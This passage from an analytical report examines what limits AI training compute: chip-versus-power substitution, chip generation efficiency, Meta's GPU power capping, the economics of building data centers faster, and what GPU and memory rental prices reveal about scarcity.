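The term (P/K)ʳ approaches 0 and a^(1/r) approaches 1, so F approaches K. If power is scarcer, the same steps give P. In the limit, F is therefore min(K, P), the rule behind the separate ceilings. With K = 1, P = 2 and equal weights, F is 1.33 when σ is 0.5, 1.17 when it is 0.2 and 1.04 when it is 0.05.

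Run length is a choice as well. A developer with a deadline can start early and train longer, or wait and buy better chips. If the compute a dollar buys improves at a continuous rate g, starting L years before the deadline yields compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's *The longest training run* put g at 0.281 a year for hardware alone, which makes the best length about 3.6 years. But waiting also brings better algorithms and larger budgets. If the same formula holds, a nine-month limit means that all these gains together multiply what a later start can achieve by nearly four each year.

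### One case worked both ways

A hypothetical developer has $60 billion and 24 months. Construction normally takes 21 months, leaving three for training. Forecasters expect the developer to be able to get enough chips for 2 GW but only 1 GW of power. Chips cost $30 billion per gigawatt. A building with power costs $10 billion for the first gigawatt, and its supply elasticity is 0.5, so the price per gigawatt rises with the square of the amount the developer buys. The developer uses chips and power in fixed proportions.

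Separate ceilings give min(2, 1) = 1 GW, or 3 gigawatt-months of training. That costs $40 billion and leaves $20 billion unspent.

In the joint model, the developer spends the rest on more capacity. If it builds x gigawatts, its budget is

30x + 10x² × x = 60,

which gives x ≈ 1.29. The price of a powered building has risen to $16.6 billion per gigawatt, but the developer still gets 29% more compute. Now suppose it can also finish a month early by paying 20% more for the building and power. It can then afford only 1.24 GW, but it trains for four months instead of three.

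| Plan | Capacity | Run | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ceiling | 1.00 GW | 3 months | 3.0 GW-months |
| Buy more power | 1.29 GW | 3 months | 3.9 GW-months |
| Buy more power and build faster | 1.24 GW | 4 months | 5.0 GW-months |
| Buy more power, with supply elasticity of 0.05 | 1.05 GW | 3 months | 3.2 GW-months |

The joint plan delivers about 65% more compute than the lowest ceiling allows. Slightly less than half of the gain comes from paying more for power, and the rest comes from the extra month. Beyond that plan, another $1 billion would add about 0.047 gigawatt-months and another day about 0.041, so a day is worth about $0.9 billion.

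The results depend heavily on the supply elasticity. In the last row, suppliers can hardly increase supply when prices rise, so the developer pays $27 billion per gigawatt for a powered building and gets only 5% more compute than the ceiling allowed.

All of these plans assume that chips cannot replace power (σ = 0). If σ were 0.5, with equal weights, the developer could buy more chips and less power, but at normal building speed its capacity would rise only from 1.29 to 1.30 GW. Substitution matters much more when the developer cannot buy more power. With power fixed at 1 GW and σ at 0.5, it could spend $50 billion on chips and get the equivalent of 1.25 GW, compared with 1 GW if σ were zero.

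### Evidence on substitution

The most direct way to replace power with chips is to run more chips at lower power. Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured how much lowering the power slows training. They made 131 training runs on up to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, limiting each GPU to between 200 and 700 watts. For each job, they divided the percentage fall in power by the percentage fall in training speed and averaged the results. The median of these averages was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and 1.43 for the initial training of mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them.

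At a ratio of 1.27, a 30% cut in GPU power slows training by about 24%. If GPUs used all the electricity, the power saved would run 43% more of them, and total output would rise by 9%. But each extra GPU also needs processors, networking and cooling. If those use as much power per GPU as before, adding GPUs raises total output only when GPUs account for at least 79% of the site's power, or 70% for mixture-of-experts models. On Epoch AI's figures, an H100 uses 700 of the 1,700 watts the site needs to run it, or 41%. Limiting GPU power to fit more chips would therefore lower total output at such a site. A mild limit might still raise it, since the ratio is an average over mild and severe limits, and newer systems may devote more of their power to the GPUs.

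These measurements show how output responds to power when the number of chips is fixed. They suggest that extra chips are a poor replacement for power in training, but they do not determine σ, which depends on how output's response to power changes as power per chip falls.

Running models for users is different because a GPU generating an answer often spends most of its time waiting for memory. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports that H200s doing this work changed speed by less than 3% at any power limit from 280 to 700 watts. The GPUs drew only 147–292 watts, so the limits saved little energy. Running them at a lower, fixed clock speed cut energy use by up to 32%, with less than 1% lost output. An operator that had reserved 700 watts for each GPU could still use lower power limits to fit more GPUs into the same power budget, as *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For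 Inference* (2026) also describes.

Formal estimates of σ exist for a different pair of inputs, research compute and labor, but they disagree. Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from four AI developers. Their basic model gave 2.58, which means the two inputs replace each other easily. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models a developer could run, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, but each of these large experiments had become more expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the results inconclusive.

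### When each method works better

Separate ceilings are a better guide than a joint choice over a year or so, when suppliers can barely respond to higher prices. They are also safer for estimating the world's total. A developer that pays more for power may be taking it from a rival, so adding up every developer's best plan would count some gigawatts twice. Separate ceilings can also rule out limits that are far from binding, such as latency, without estimates of elasticities.

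The joint model is better for one developer planning several years ahead, because the developer can order new supply, pay for speed and change the length of its training run. But the model needs elasticities that nobody has measured well. In the example above, lowering the supply elasticity from 0.5 to 0.05 removed most of the gain from buying more power.

Epoch AI's own model of AI and the economy, *GATE* (2025), also chooses investment over time, but it cannot show which input binds, or whether extra money should go to power plants or chip factories. It combines chips, factories and data centers into a single stock of compute and leaves out the availability of data. It represents scarcity only as a cost that rises with the speed of expansion, with an exponent above 2, so it can estimate what faster growth would cost. If the exponent is 3 and the model's other cost parameter is 1, expanding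 at a rate that adds the whole existing stock in a year costs 2.3 times as much per unit as expanding very slowly.

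## Trading chip efficiency against electricity

How much computing a gigawatt supports depends on the chips. A chip's compute per watt is the work it does divided by the power it needs, including its share of the power for networking and other equipment. Compute per wafer is the total work done by all the working chips made from one silicon wafer. Compute per watt matters most when electricity is scarce, and compute per wafer matters more when chip factories are the limit. A new generation of chips usually improves both, though not equally.

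### How recent generations compare

Meta's engineers compared two GPU generations when they planned a cluster with 150 MW for its computing equipment. At full power, the site could run about 108,000 H100s or 74,000 of Nvidia's later GB200 GPUs (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026, *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*). Each GB200 GPU would do 2.5 times as much training work as an H100 and take up 2.0 kW of the site's power instead of 1.4 kW, so work per watt rises about 1.7-fold. But a GB200 GPU has two large logic dies, made on a similar process to the H100's single die, so work per wafer rises only about 1.25-fold if yields are equal.

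Rubin, the next generation, gains more per wafer. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) uses early results from a pre-production rack serving the model DeepSeek R1. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, Rubin was about 1.5 times cheaper per token than GB200, although each Rubin GPU cost $3.57 an hour to own and run, compared with $1.84 for a GB200 GPU. Those figures imply that a Rubin GPU does about 2.9 times as much work. A Rubin rack draws 220 kW, against 145 kW for a GB200 rack according to Tom's Hardware, so work per watt rises about 1.9-fold. Rubin still has two main logic dies, now made on N3, and Epoch AI estimates that a 3-nanometer wafer costs only about 8% more than a 4-nanometer one.

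| Change of chip | Task | Work per chip | Work per watt | Work per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to GB200 | Training | 2.5× | 1.7× | 1.25× |
| GB200 to Rubin | Serving users | 2.9× | 1.9× | Up to 2.9× |

Rubin's gain per wafer is an upper limit because some of its circuits have moved to separate small dies, which also need wafers, and because yields on N3 may be lower. The gains per watt fit the longer trend reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which found that efficiency had doubled about every two years.

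The advantage of a new chip also depends on how fast the user wants answers. Compared with GB300, an improved Blackwell system, Rubin produces about twice as many tokens per megawatt at ordinary speeds and about four times as many near 200 tokens a second. GB200 cannot reach 300 tokens a second with any amount of power. Nvidia's headline tenfold gain compares Rubin with a GB200 running 2025 software. Better software has since closed much of that gap, so chips can become more efficient after purchase.

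Published per-megawatt figures measure power differently. Ibarra and colleagues count all the electricity a site draws from the utility. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), a test of how many coding agents a system can serve at once, counts only the power used by the GPUs and their memory. Leaving out the site's other power use makes any chip look more efficient, especially one that needs a lot of networking and cooling.

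### Keeping old chips or replacing them

Suppose a site has 1 GW of power and 300,000 new chips, each of which delivers 5 units of compute for 2 kW. The owner also has 400,000 old chips, each of which delivers 1 unit for 1.4 kW. The new chips use 0.6 GW, and the remaining 0.4 GW runs about 286,000 of the old ones. The site delivers

300,000 × 5 + 286,000 × 1 ≈ 1.79 million units.

If another new chip arrives, the owner must switch off about 1.4 old chips to power it. The net gain is 5 − 1.4 ≈ 3.6 units. Another kilowatt would run about 0.7 of an old chip and add 0.7 units. Both shadow prices are above zero, so chips and power bind at once, even though each chip needs a fixed amount of power. The result changes with the number of new chips:

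| New chips on hand | Old chips running | Total compute | Gain from one more new chip | Gain from one more kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 400,000 | 1.40 million | 5 | 0 |
| 300,000 | 286,000 | 1.79 million | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 400,000 | 143,000 | 2.14 million | 3.6 | 0.7 |
| 600,000 | 0 | 2.50 million | 0 | 2.5 |

With 200,000 new chips, the owner can run everything and has 40 MW to spare, so only chips bind. Between 220,000 and 500,000, the owner has to switch off old chips to power each additional new one. Beyond 500,000, the new chips use all the power and some of them sit idle, so only power binds.

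In the two middle rows, a new chip is worth as much as 5 kW of added capacity. On Bernstein's figures for a one-gigawatt site, land, buildings and equipment for 5 kW cost about $63,500. If a new chip and its share of the rack cost less than that, the owner gets more compute per dollar by buying chips; if they cost more, the owner gets more by building capacity and switching the old chips back on.

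An old chip is cheap to keep running if there is spare power. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the 1.4 kW needed to run an H100 costs 21 cents an hour, while Patel has seen AI companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for H100s. If there is no spare power, keeping the old chip means giving up the work that new chips could do with the same electricity, which is 3.5 times as much. Meta's planners estimated that a site full of H100s could do 1.9 times as much training work if GB200s replaced them, though that would mean buying about 86,000 GPUs. The owner could then move the H100s to any site with spare power.

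For some work, old chips are less useful than their peak speed suggests. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Raw compute counts only arithmetic operations, but agents also need fast memory and fast links between chips, and new chips improve both. An owner with both old and new chips should therefore give the old ones work that users do not need quickly.

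### Running chips below their rated power

Meta also planned to fit more chips into its site by running each one below full power. A GB200 can draw up to 1,200 watts, and the engineers looked for the power limit p that would give the most total output:

total output = site power × f(p) ÷ g(p)

f(p) is the speed of one GPU at limit p, and g(p) is all the power the site must set aside for that GPU, including power for its processor and networking. Lowering the limit is worthwhile as long as g falls by a larger percentage than f.

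In Meta's simulations, limiting each GPU to 1,000 watts made it 5% slower but raised the cluster's output by 9%, because the site could hold more GPUs. At 900 watts, each GPU was 12% slower and the gain shrank to 6%. The engineers chose 960 watts. They expected each GPU to be about 5% slower, but the site could hold 86,000 GPUs instead of 74,000 and do 10–11% more work.

Meta installed only about 83,000 GPUs, partly because its network switches had too few ports for more. On the same figures, this smaller number reduces the gain to about 7%. All of these gains rest partly on simulation, since Meta never built the 74,000-GPU version. Once the cluster was running, the engineers measured the racks' power use and found room to raise the limit to 1,020 watts, which improved performance by 2–3%. They gained about 2% more performance with software that lowers the limits only when part of the electrical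 system is close to its maximum.

A mild power limit reduces speed only slightly because only some of the work needs full power. Large matrix multiplications slow down, but communication between GPUs barely changes, and a GB200 reads its memory as fast at 1,000 watts as at 1,200. At 800 watts, its memory bandwidth is 15% lower. In Meta's simulations, lowering the limit from 1,200 to 1,000 watts saved more than 3% of GPU power for each 1% of speed lost. From 1,000 to 900 watts, the ratio was only about 1.4. That is close to the average ratios of 1.27 and 1.43 that Colangelo and colleagues measured on H200s over a wide range of limits. Their measurements suggested that adding power-limited GPUs would rarely be worthwhile. The two findings are consistent if almost all the benefit comes from the first mild cut.

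Running more GPUs at reduced power is a poor trade for a company short of chips. Under its plan, Meta needed 16% more GPUs and 16% more HBM to do 10–11% more work. With enough electricity, the same GPUs at full power would have done 16% more work. Ardestani and colleagues write that electricity has overtaken accelerators as the main limit on AI, and Meta's choice makes sense only if that was true for Meta.

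### Making accelerators on older processes

Chipmakers could get around an EUV shortage by going back to 7-nanometer factories, but this would increase power use. Patel's interviewer argued for doing so. Nvidia's 7-nanometer chip, the A100, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and he said a Blackwell chip performs roughly three times as many. Some of the improvement came from better design, which a new 7-nanometer chip could copy. He suggested that the older factories might add another 50 or 100 GW of AI chips.

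Patel objects that comparing chips at 16 bits understates the A100's disadvantage, because Nvidia designed later generations for shorter number formats, which need less circuitry. A new 7-nanometer design could use those formats too, but each chip would still have less computing power, so more data would have to travel between chips. He estimates that data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between chips in a rack, and about a tenth of that between racks. DeepSeek was splitting a model across 160 GPUs well over a year before the interview.

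Patel said that putting more dies into each package helps because less data has to leave it, but a 3-nanometer chip can use the same packaging. Very large packages also have drawbacks. Tesla's Dojo joined 25 chips in a wafer-sized package but had no room for HBM, and it was poorly suited to the kind of model now in general use.

Patel's most striking evidence, the 20-fold gap between Hopper and Blackwell on some models, does not settle the question. Nvidia made both generations on similar processes, so the gap must come mainly from design and networking. A new 7-nanometer chip could use some of the same improvements. The gap also applies to serving users quickly, whereas for training, Meta's engineers expected only a 2.5-fold difference per GPU.

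A stronger objection is that extra logic dies from older factories would have done little to ease the shortage of memory and packaging in 2025. That year, the four largest designers of AI chips used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of its advanced logic, according to Epoch AI.

Memory also limits how much an older process could save on EUV tools. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs about 2 million EUV passes, 1.1 million of them for 3-nanometer logic. Making 7-nanometer logic with older lithography would avoid those 1.1 million passes, but the other 0.9 million, mostly for memory, would remain. If a gigawatt of 7-nanometer chips needed the same memory, it would have to deliver more than 45% of a Rubin gigawatt's compute to get more compute from each EUV pass. The H100 is made on a newer process than 7-nanometer,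 yet it delivers only about 30% of Rubin's compute per watt, based on multiplying the gains in the first table. Chips that did less work might need less memory, which would lower that threshold, but they would still need far more electricity for the same compute.

Export controls have already forced Huawei to make this trade. Its manufacturer, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as TSMC's N3, according to Epoch AI. Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them and using more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the company's site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of power for computing equipment. That is 2.1 kW for each, compared with 1.4 kW for the H100s in Meta's plan. But more electricity can't make up for a shortage of HBM, and Epoch AI expects that shortage to keep Huawei's 2026 output below 4% of Nvidia's.

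### Memory, networks, space and chips that work in step

Large models make old chips harder to use. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up nearly 1,500 gigabytes at about four bits per parameter, according to figures in Ibarra and colleagues. Six Rubin GPUs can hold that, but it would take 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for users' data. More electricity doesn't give an H100 more memory, and splitting a model across more chips sends more of its traffic over slow links.

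In most large training runs, the chips work in step, so they can go only as fast as the slowest one. If the 300,000 new and 286,000 old chips in the earlier example split the work of one run equally, they would all work at the old chips' speed and deliver 586,000 units, compared with 1.5 million from the new chips alone. Developers can give old chips a smaller share of the work, but using them for something else is usually simpler. Extra power therefore adds nothing to a run on the new chips alone, though it is still useful to the company as a whole.

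Running GPUs in step also leaves some power unused. Electricity reaches Meta's racks through switchboards, each with its own limit. On average they had about 160 kW to spare, or 100 watts per GPU, but 13% of them had less than 50 kW. Because one slow GPU holds up the whole job, the switchboard with the least spare power limits every GPU. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that this left 5–10% of the site's power unused. Moving GPU racks to even out the load would have meant re-laying too much fiber.

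When chips pause together to exchange results, the site's power use also swings sharply, which can damage equipment and threaten the grid. Meta's engineers developed software that fills the pauses with meaningless calculations. This slows training by less than 3%, but it wastes up to about 800 watts per GPU during the pauses.

More chips also need more floor space. Meta's building was designed for air cooling, so each rack of 36 liquid-cooled GB200s needs two more racks beside it to cool the liquid. At that ratio, the 12,000 extra GPUs in the 960-watt plan take up about 1,000 rack positions. H100s fit 16 to a rack and need no cooling racks, but a GB200 rack with its two cooling racks still does nearly twice as much work per rack position. An owner who runs out of space would therefore retire the H100s even with electricity to spare.

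## Spending money to build data centers sooner

A developer short of electricity can pay to get it sooner by buying its own generators or taking over a site that already has a grid connection. This is often expensive, but waiting delays rental income. In March 2026, Patel and his interviewer estimated that a gigawatt of AI capacity rents for roughly $10–13 billion a year. At that rate, opening a one-gigawatt data center six months earlier brings in about $5–6.5 billion in additional rent, before costs.

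### What a delay costs

The share of that rent a late developer loses depends on whether it has already bought the chips. Patel estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and that recent leases range from about $2.00 to $2.40. If the chips are sitting in a warehouse, the developer loses nearly all the rent. If it can put off buying them, it also puts off most of the costs and loses only the margin of $0.60 to $1.00 an hour. At those margins, a six-month delay costs the developer about $1.5–2.7 billion per gigawatt.

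*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of an off-grid power plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. Six months of full rent would roughly cover that cost, but the margin alone would take 11 to 20 months to cover it. This comparison slightly understates the plant's value, because the plant keeps supplying electricity for years and can serve as backup if a grid connection arrives.

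Holbrook and colleagues give a much shorter payback of 20 days, assuming that a leading AI company can earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt by selling its models' output at list prices. The whole gigawatt would have to serve customers paying those prices, with nothing left for training. Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026, and Patel had estimated its capacity at 2–2.5 GW two months earlier, so it was earning roughly $20 billion a year per gigawatt. At that rate, the plant would cost about three months of revenue from the gigawatt it powers, which is still cheap if it brings that gigawatt online a year sooner.

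Some buyers pay far more than the usual rent for compute available within months. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, compared with about $12 billion at ordinary rates. But SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google let the tenant cancel on 90 days' notice, so a builder cannot count on such a price for long.

These sums explain why developers accept inefficient generators, a choice that Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* says makes no sense on the surface. An efficient gas plant burns about 7,000 BTU of gas per kilowatt-hour. With gas at $7.70 per million BTU, a plant that is 30% less efficient adds about 2.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour. For a one-gigawatt data center, that comes to about $200 million a year, or about one week's rent.

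### The speed-adjusted cost of energy

Newkirk and colleagues worked out when a faster but more expensive power source is worth it. They modeled a site with 100,000 H100s and a peak load of about 131 MW at 4,317 points across the continental United States, and compared four ways to power it:

- solar panels and batteries, with alternating current (AC) wiring
- solar panels and batteries, with direct current (DC) wiring
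- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- a grid connection

Each off-grid design had to meet the site's full load at least 99% of the time. The DC design is cheaper than the AC one by an average of 18%, or 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current, so the DC design needs no inverters and loses less energy in conversion. About 90% of the panels' output reaches the computing equipment, compared with 83% in the AC design.

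The cost of solar depends more on the longest cloudy spell than on the year's total sunshine, because the batteries have to last through it. Solar power came out at 21 cents per kilowatt-hour in western Colorado and 61 cents in foggy northern California, at sites with nearly the same annual sunlight.

On energy cost alone, the grid usually wins. Newkirk and colleagues then add the computing that a developer loses while it waits for power:

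lost compute in year t = idle hours × number of chips × value of a chip-hour

speed-adjusted cost = Σ [(capital + operating costs + lost compute) ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)] / Σ [energy delivered ÷ (1 + r)^(t + 0.5)]

Both sums run over every year t from the start of the project to year 27. The discount rate r is 7%, and the extra half-year places each year's costs in the middle of that year. A chip-hour is valued at $2.40, the market rent for an H100, because a company with no better use for its chips could rent them out.

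If an hour of H100 use is worth $2.40, each year of waiting costs the 100,000-chip site $2.1 billion. An H100 and its share of the site's other equipment draw about one kilowatt, so paying 20 cents more per kilowatt-hour for electricity adds only about 20 cents to the cost of each chip-hour.

If solar takes two years, gas four and the grid two and a half to five, the DC solar design is cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas takes only three years, DC solar is cheapest in about 55%, gas in 35% and the grid in 9%.

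These are shares of the country's land, and developers do not choose sites at random. Connecting to the grid is the better option in East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and a connection takes about three years. A developer free to build anywhere might well build there.

### How far the result depends on the value of a chip-hour

Newkirk and colleagues recalculated the cost, in cents per kilowatt-hour, for a site in southeastern Colorado using different values for a chip-hour.

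| Option | Energy only | Chip-hour at $1.00 | Chip-hour at $2.40 | Chip-hour at $4.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC solar | 29 | 47 | 73 | 103 |
| AC solar | 37 | 56 | 82 | 112 |
| Gas, 4 years | 17 | 63 | 126 | 199 |

The cost of lost compute rises in proportion to the value of a chip-hour, so these figures imply that DC solar beats four-year gas here whenever a chip-hour is worth more than about 43 cents. That ranking hardly depends on the $2.40 figure.

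The comparison with the grid is much more sensitive to the value of a chip-hour. In the median location, DC solar beats the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. The threshold is below $1.00 in the sunniest regions and above $4.00 in some cloudy ones. If the developer can put off buying chips, the right value for a chip-hour is closer to the $1.00 margin than to the $2.40 rent, and the grid would then beat solar in more than half of the country. A company would need to earn about $3.00 from each H100-hour for its margin to reach $1.61. A leading AI developer may well earn that, but an ordinary company renting out H100s at Patel's prices does not.

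The assumed time to build a gas plant matters at least as much. If the Colorado gas plant took two years, its speed-adjusted cost would fall from 126 to 65 cents, below DC solar's 73. The study models only turbines, not reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) gives lead times of 15–24 months for those engines, so a gas plant can be about as quick as solar if its air permit and pipeline arrive on time.

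Solar also needs a lot of land. One of the study's designs uses 447 MW of panels to power a 65 MW site in southern California. At that ratio, a gigawatt site would need about 45 square miles of panels. Building at a larger scale lowers the unit cost of gas power but not of solar.

The study also leaves out the substations and power lines that a large new customer may require, which makes the grid look too cheap. But it favors solar by assuming a mature supply of high-power DC equipment, some of which is not yet on the market. The study makes a strong case that developers should pay to build sooner, but a weaker case that they should use solar to do it.

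### How builders have saved time

Very large AI sites begin operating between just over one year and about 3.6 years after construction starts, according to Epoch AI's figures in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). xAI, now part of SpaceX, has repeatedly beaten those times. The figures below come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues.

| Project | Main method | Time |
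|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Converted building, rented generators | 122 days |
| Colossus 2, first 200 MW | Converted building | 6 months |
| MiniHard, 450–500 MW | New building | About 5 months, forecast |
| Southaven power plant, from 495 MW to over 1.2 GW | 42 more turbines | 5 months |

The times are not all comparable. MiniHard's five months run from when its frame went up, while Epoch AI counts from the start of land clearing. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say all 300 MW of Colossus 1 was built in the 122 days, but Pandey and colleagues describe a 100,000-GPU cluster built in four months, which would be about 140 MW at 1.4 kilowatts per H100.

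xAI avoided waiting for grid power by renting temporary generators. It used 16 MW turbines small enough to travel by truck, along with 34 truck-mounted engines, and had them running within weeks. At Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe installed ten turbines with 360 MW of capacity so that OpenAI's site could start before its full grid supply arrived. Training runs can tolerate some outages, so neither site needed as many spare generators as a site serving users would. Newkirk and colleagues similarly find that with solar power, raising availability from 90% to 99% pays for itself in nearly every climate, but raising it further to 99.9% does not in any climate.

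Meta's supplier in Ohio appears to have taken whatever equipment it could get. Its Socrates South plant combines 30 turbines and engines of four models, and has 306 MW of capacity to deliver 200 MW. The mixture makes maintenance harder, but the supplier didn't have to wait for one manufacturer to provide everything. Meta has also saved construction time in Ohio by putting servers in tents.

Factory-built parts reduce the work on site. Bloom Energy's fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, arrive as modules that crews set on concrete pads and connect within weeks. A large combined-cycle gas plant, which uses its exhaust heat to generate more power, can take over 24 months to assemble. Fuel cells cost $3,000–4,000 per kilowatt, while engines and small turbines cost $1,500–2,000. For a gigawatt, the difference is $1–2.5 billion, or about one to three months of rent.

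Anthropic is also saving time by having several developers build at once. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists five separately financed sites that will together supply 1.43 GW of computing equipment. The developers already held power connections, permits or equipment that a new site would have to wait for. But the largest site has only 430 MW, so this helps Anthropic's total compute more than it helps a training run that must fit on one site.

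### When a faster building earns nothing

A data center that opens before its chips arrive earns no rent. Suppose a developer could get solar power in two years or a grid connection in four. If chips are available from year two, choosing solar gains two years of computing. If they arrive in year three, it gains one year, and if they arrive in year four, it gains none, even though the developer has paid more for electricity.

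Newkirk and colleagues acknowledge that their formula counts lost compute from the first day of the project, when no sensible company would have bought its chips yet. This barely affects the ranking of the four options as long as chips are available when the fastest one is ready, because all four lose the same compute up to that date. If the chips come later, the ranking can change, so they advise companies to use their own delivery dates.

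Once the walls are up, a data center needs other work besides installing power. Epoch AI's timelines normally allow 150 days between a finished roof and the first operation for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network, so its opening dates are partly estimates. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* notes a further lag between a data center being ready and its GPUs running.

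On-site power often arrives late as well. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for on-site power at AI data centers, but expect only about 3 GW of US computing capacity to be running on it by the end of 2026. Most of the gap exists because the orders are recent, with about 20 GW placed in the second quarter alone, but some of it comes from delayed projects. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant to fuel a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites, and satellite images suggest that the project will miss its 2027 target, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*. If a developer pays extra to open two years sooner and a pipeline problem then delays it by a year, it gets only half the head start it paid for.

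### Bidding for equipment that is sold out

A company can pay to get equipment sooner without increasing the world's supply. Suppose a manufacturer will deliver a 500 MW set of turbines to one developer in January and another set to a second developer in July. If the second developer pays to swap delivery dates, total compute stays the same, but the second developer gains about $2.5–3.25 billion in rent and the first loses the same amount.

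The swap does raise the total if the first developer's chips will not arrive until July. The turbines then go to a site that can use them immediately, and 500 MW of computing starts six months earlier with no additional turbines. Holbrook and colleagues see a secondary market emerging for turbines from failed projects, which could also let computing start sooner.

The same thing happens with chips. Patel says that as older H100 contracts expire, AI companies that need compute quickly outbid the previous tenants.

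High prices eventually bring new supply, but turbine manufacturers' plans at the end of 2025, as Pandey and colleagues describe them, were cautious. GE Vernova promised 24 GW of turbines a year, which would only return it to its 2007–2016 output. Neither it nor Siemens Energy intended to enlarge its factories, though Siemens Energy planned to go from about 20 GW a year to more than 30 GW by 2028–30. A manufacturer that wanted to expand faster would also need more turbine blades, and four firms make most of the West's supply.

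Supply has grown faster among makers of smaller equipment. In late 2025, 12 manufacturers had won large orders for on-site power at data centers. By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues counted 22, many of them makers of reciprocating engines. Caterpillar plans to double its engine production between 2024 and 2030, and Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner, now sells turbines too.

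Even some of this growth is supply diverted from other industries. Wärtsilä's engines also power ships, and the firms that cast turbine blades also supply jet engine makers. Outbidding another AI developer for an engine usually doesn't add to the world's AI compute, but outbidding a shipyard does if chips are waiting for the power.

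## What prices reveal about which input is scarce

In a free market, an input that limits AI scaling should sell well above its cost of production, because sellers who cannot supply every AI developer raise the price until enough of them give up. When sellers have capacity to spare, competition should push the price down close to that cost.

### GPU rental

According to Patel, some AI developers leased H100s in March 2026 for as much as $2.40 an hour, against a cost of about $1.40. In mid-October, an index of actual deals at smaller cloud companies was $2.74 an hour, about twice that cost, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price across 36 listings was higher, at $3.53. The October prices are only loosely comparable with the $2.40 leases from March, because those leases ran for two or three years.

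Buyers can't get as many new chips as they want, so the price of an H100, a 2022 design, depends on what it can earn. That amount has risen because models have improved. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is much better than GPT-4 and needs less computing per token, so the same H100 produces more tokens and each is worth more. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years while raising the price by 50–100%. If buyers could get all the new chips they wanted, an H100 that rented for $2 in 2024 would rent for about $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

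Demand has also grown faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated in May that the number of tokens users wanted was growing about tenfold a year, while the number the world's chips could produce from a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. The demand figure is rough because it combines tokens from small and large models, and because prices changed over the period.

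Newer chips have a bigger markup. Internetua's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two rental price indexes for Nvidia's B200 in early December. The data company Ornn's index had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months, and SemiAnalysis' had risen from $5.52 to $6.62. A GB200 system, which uses the same GPU, costs about $1.84 per GPU-hour to own and run, so the December rents are 3.6 to 4.8 times cost. That cost assumes the chip is always in use, but chips rented by the hour are sometimes idle.

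Other reports suggest that chips have become less scarce. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described sudden excess supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, which cut its Blackwell rents from $15.50 to about $11 an hour. New US limits on Chinese customers also freed capacity, perhaps 1 GW by one cloud executive's estimate in Internetua. But SpaceX's reduced price is still above both indexes, and Ornn recorded only one small dip when the limits took effect. This looks more like the end of an unusual premium than a glut, though a few weeks of data aren't enough to be sure.

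Token prices fell in 2026 while GPU rents rose. The cost per token can fall even when rents rise, because better software can produce more tokens from each GPU-hour. If rents rise 40% while software doubles the tokens per hour, the cost per token falls by 30%. The two prices alone are therefore not enough to support the conclusion of Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, that AI's costs increasingly exceed what companies can charge for it. Growth in AI spending has slowed sharply, most of all among the heaviest users, which is a more worrying sign for cloud companies. If the slowdown lasts, rents could fall without any new supply.

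### Memory

Memory has the clearest price signal of any input. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*. The average price therefore rose about 4.5-fold:

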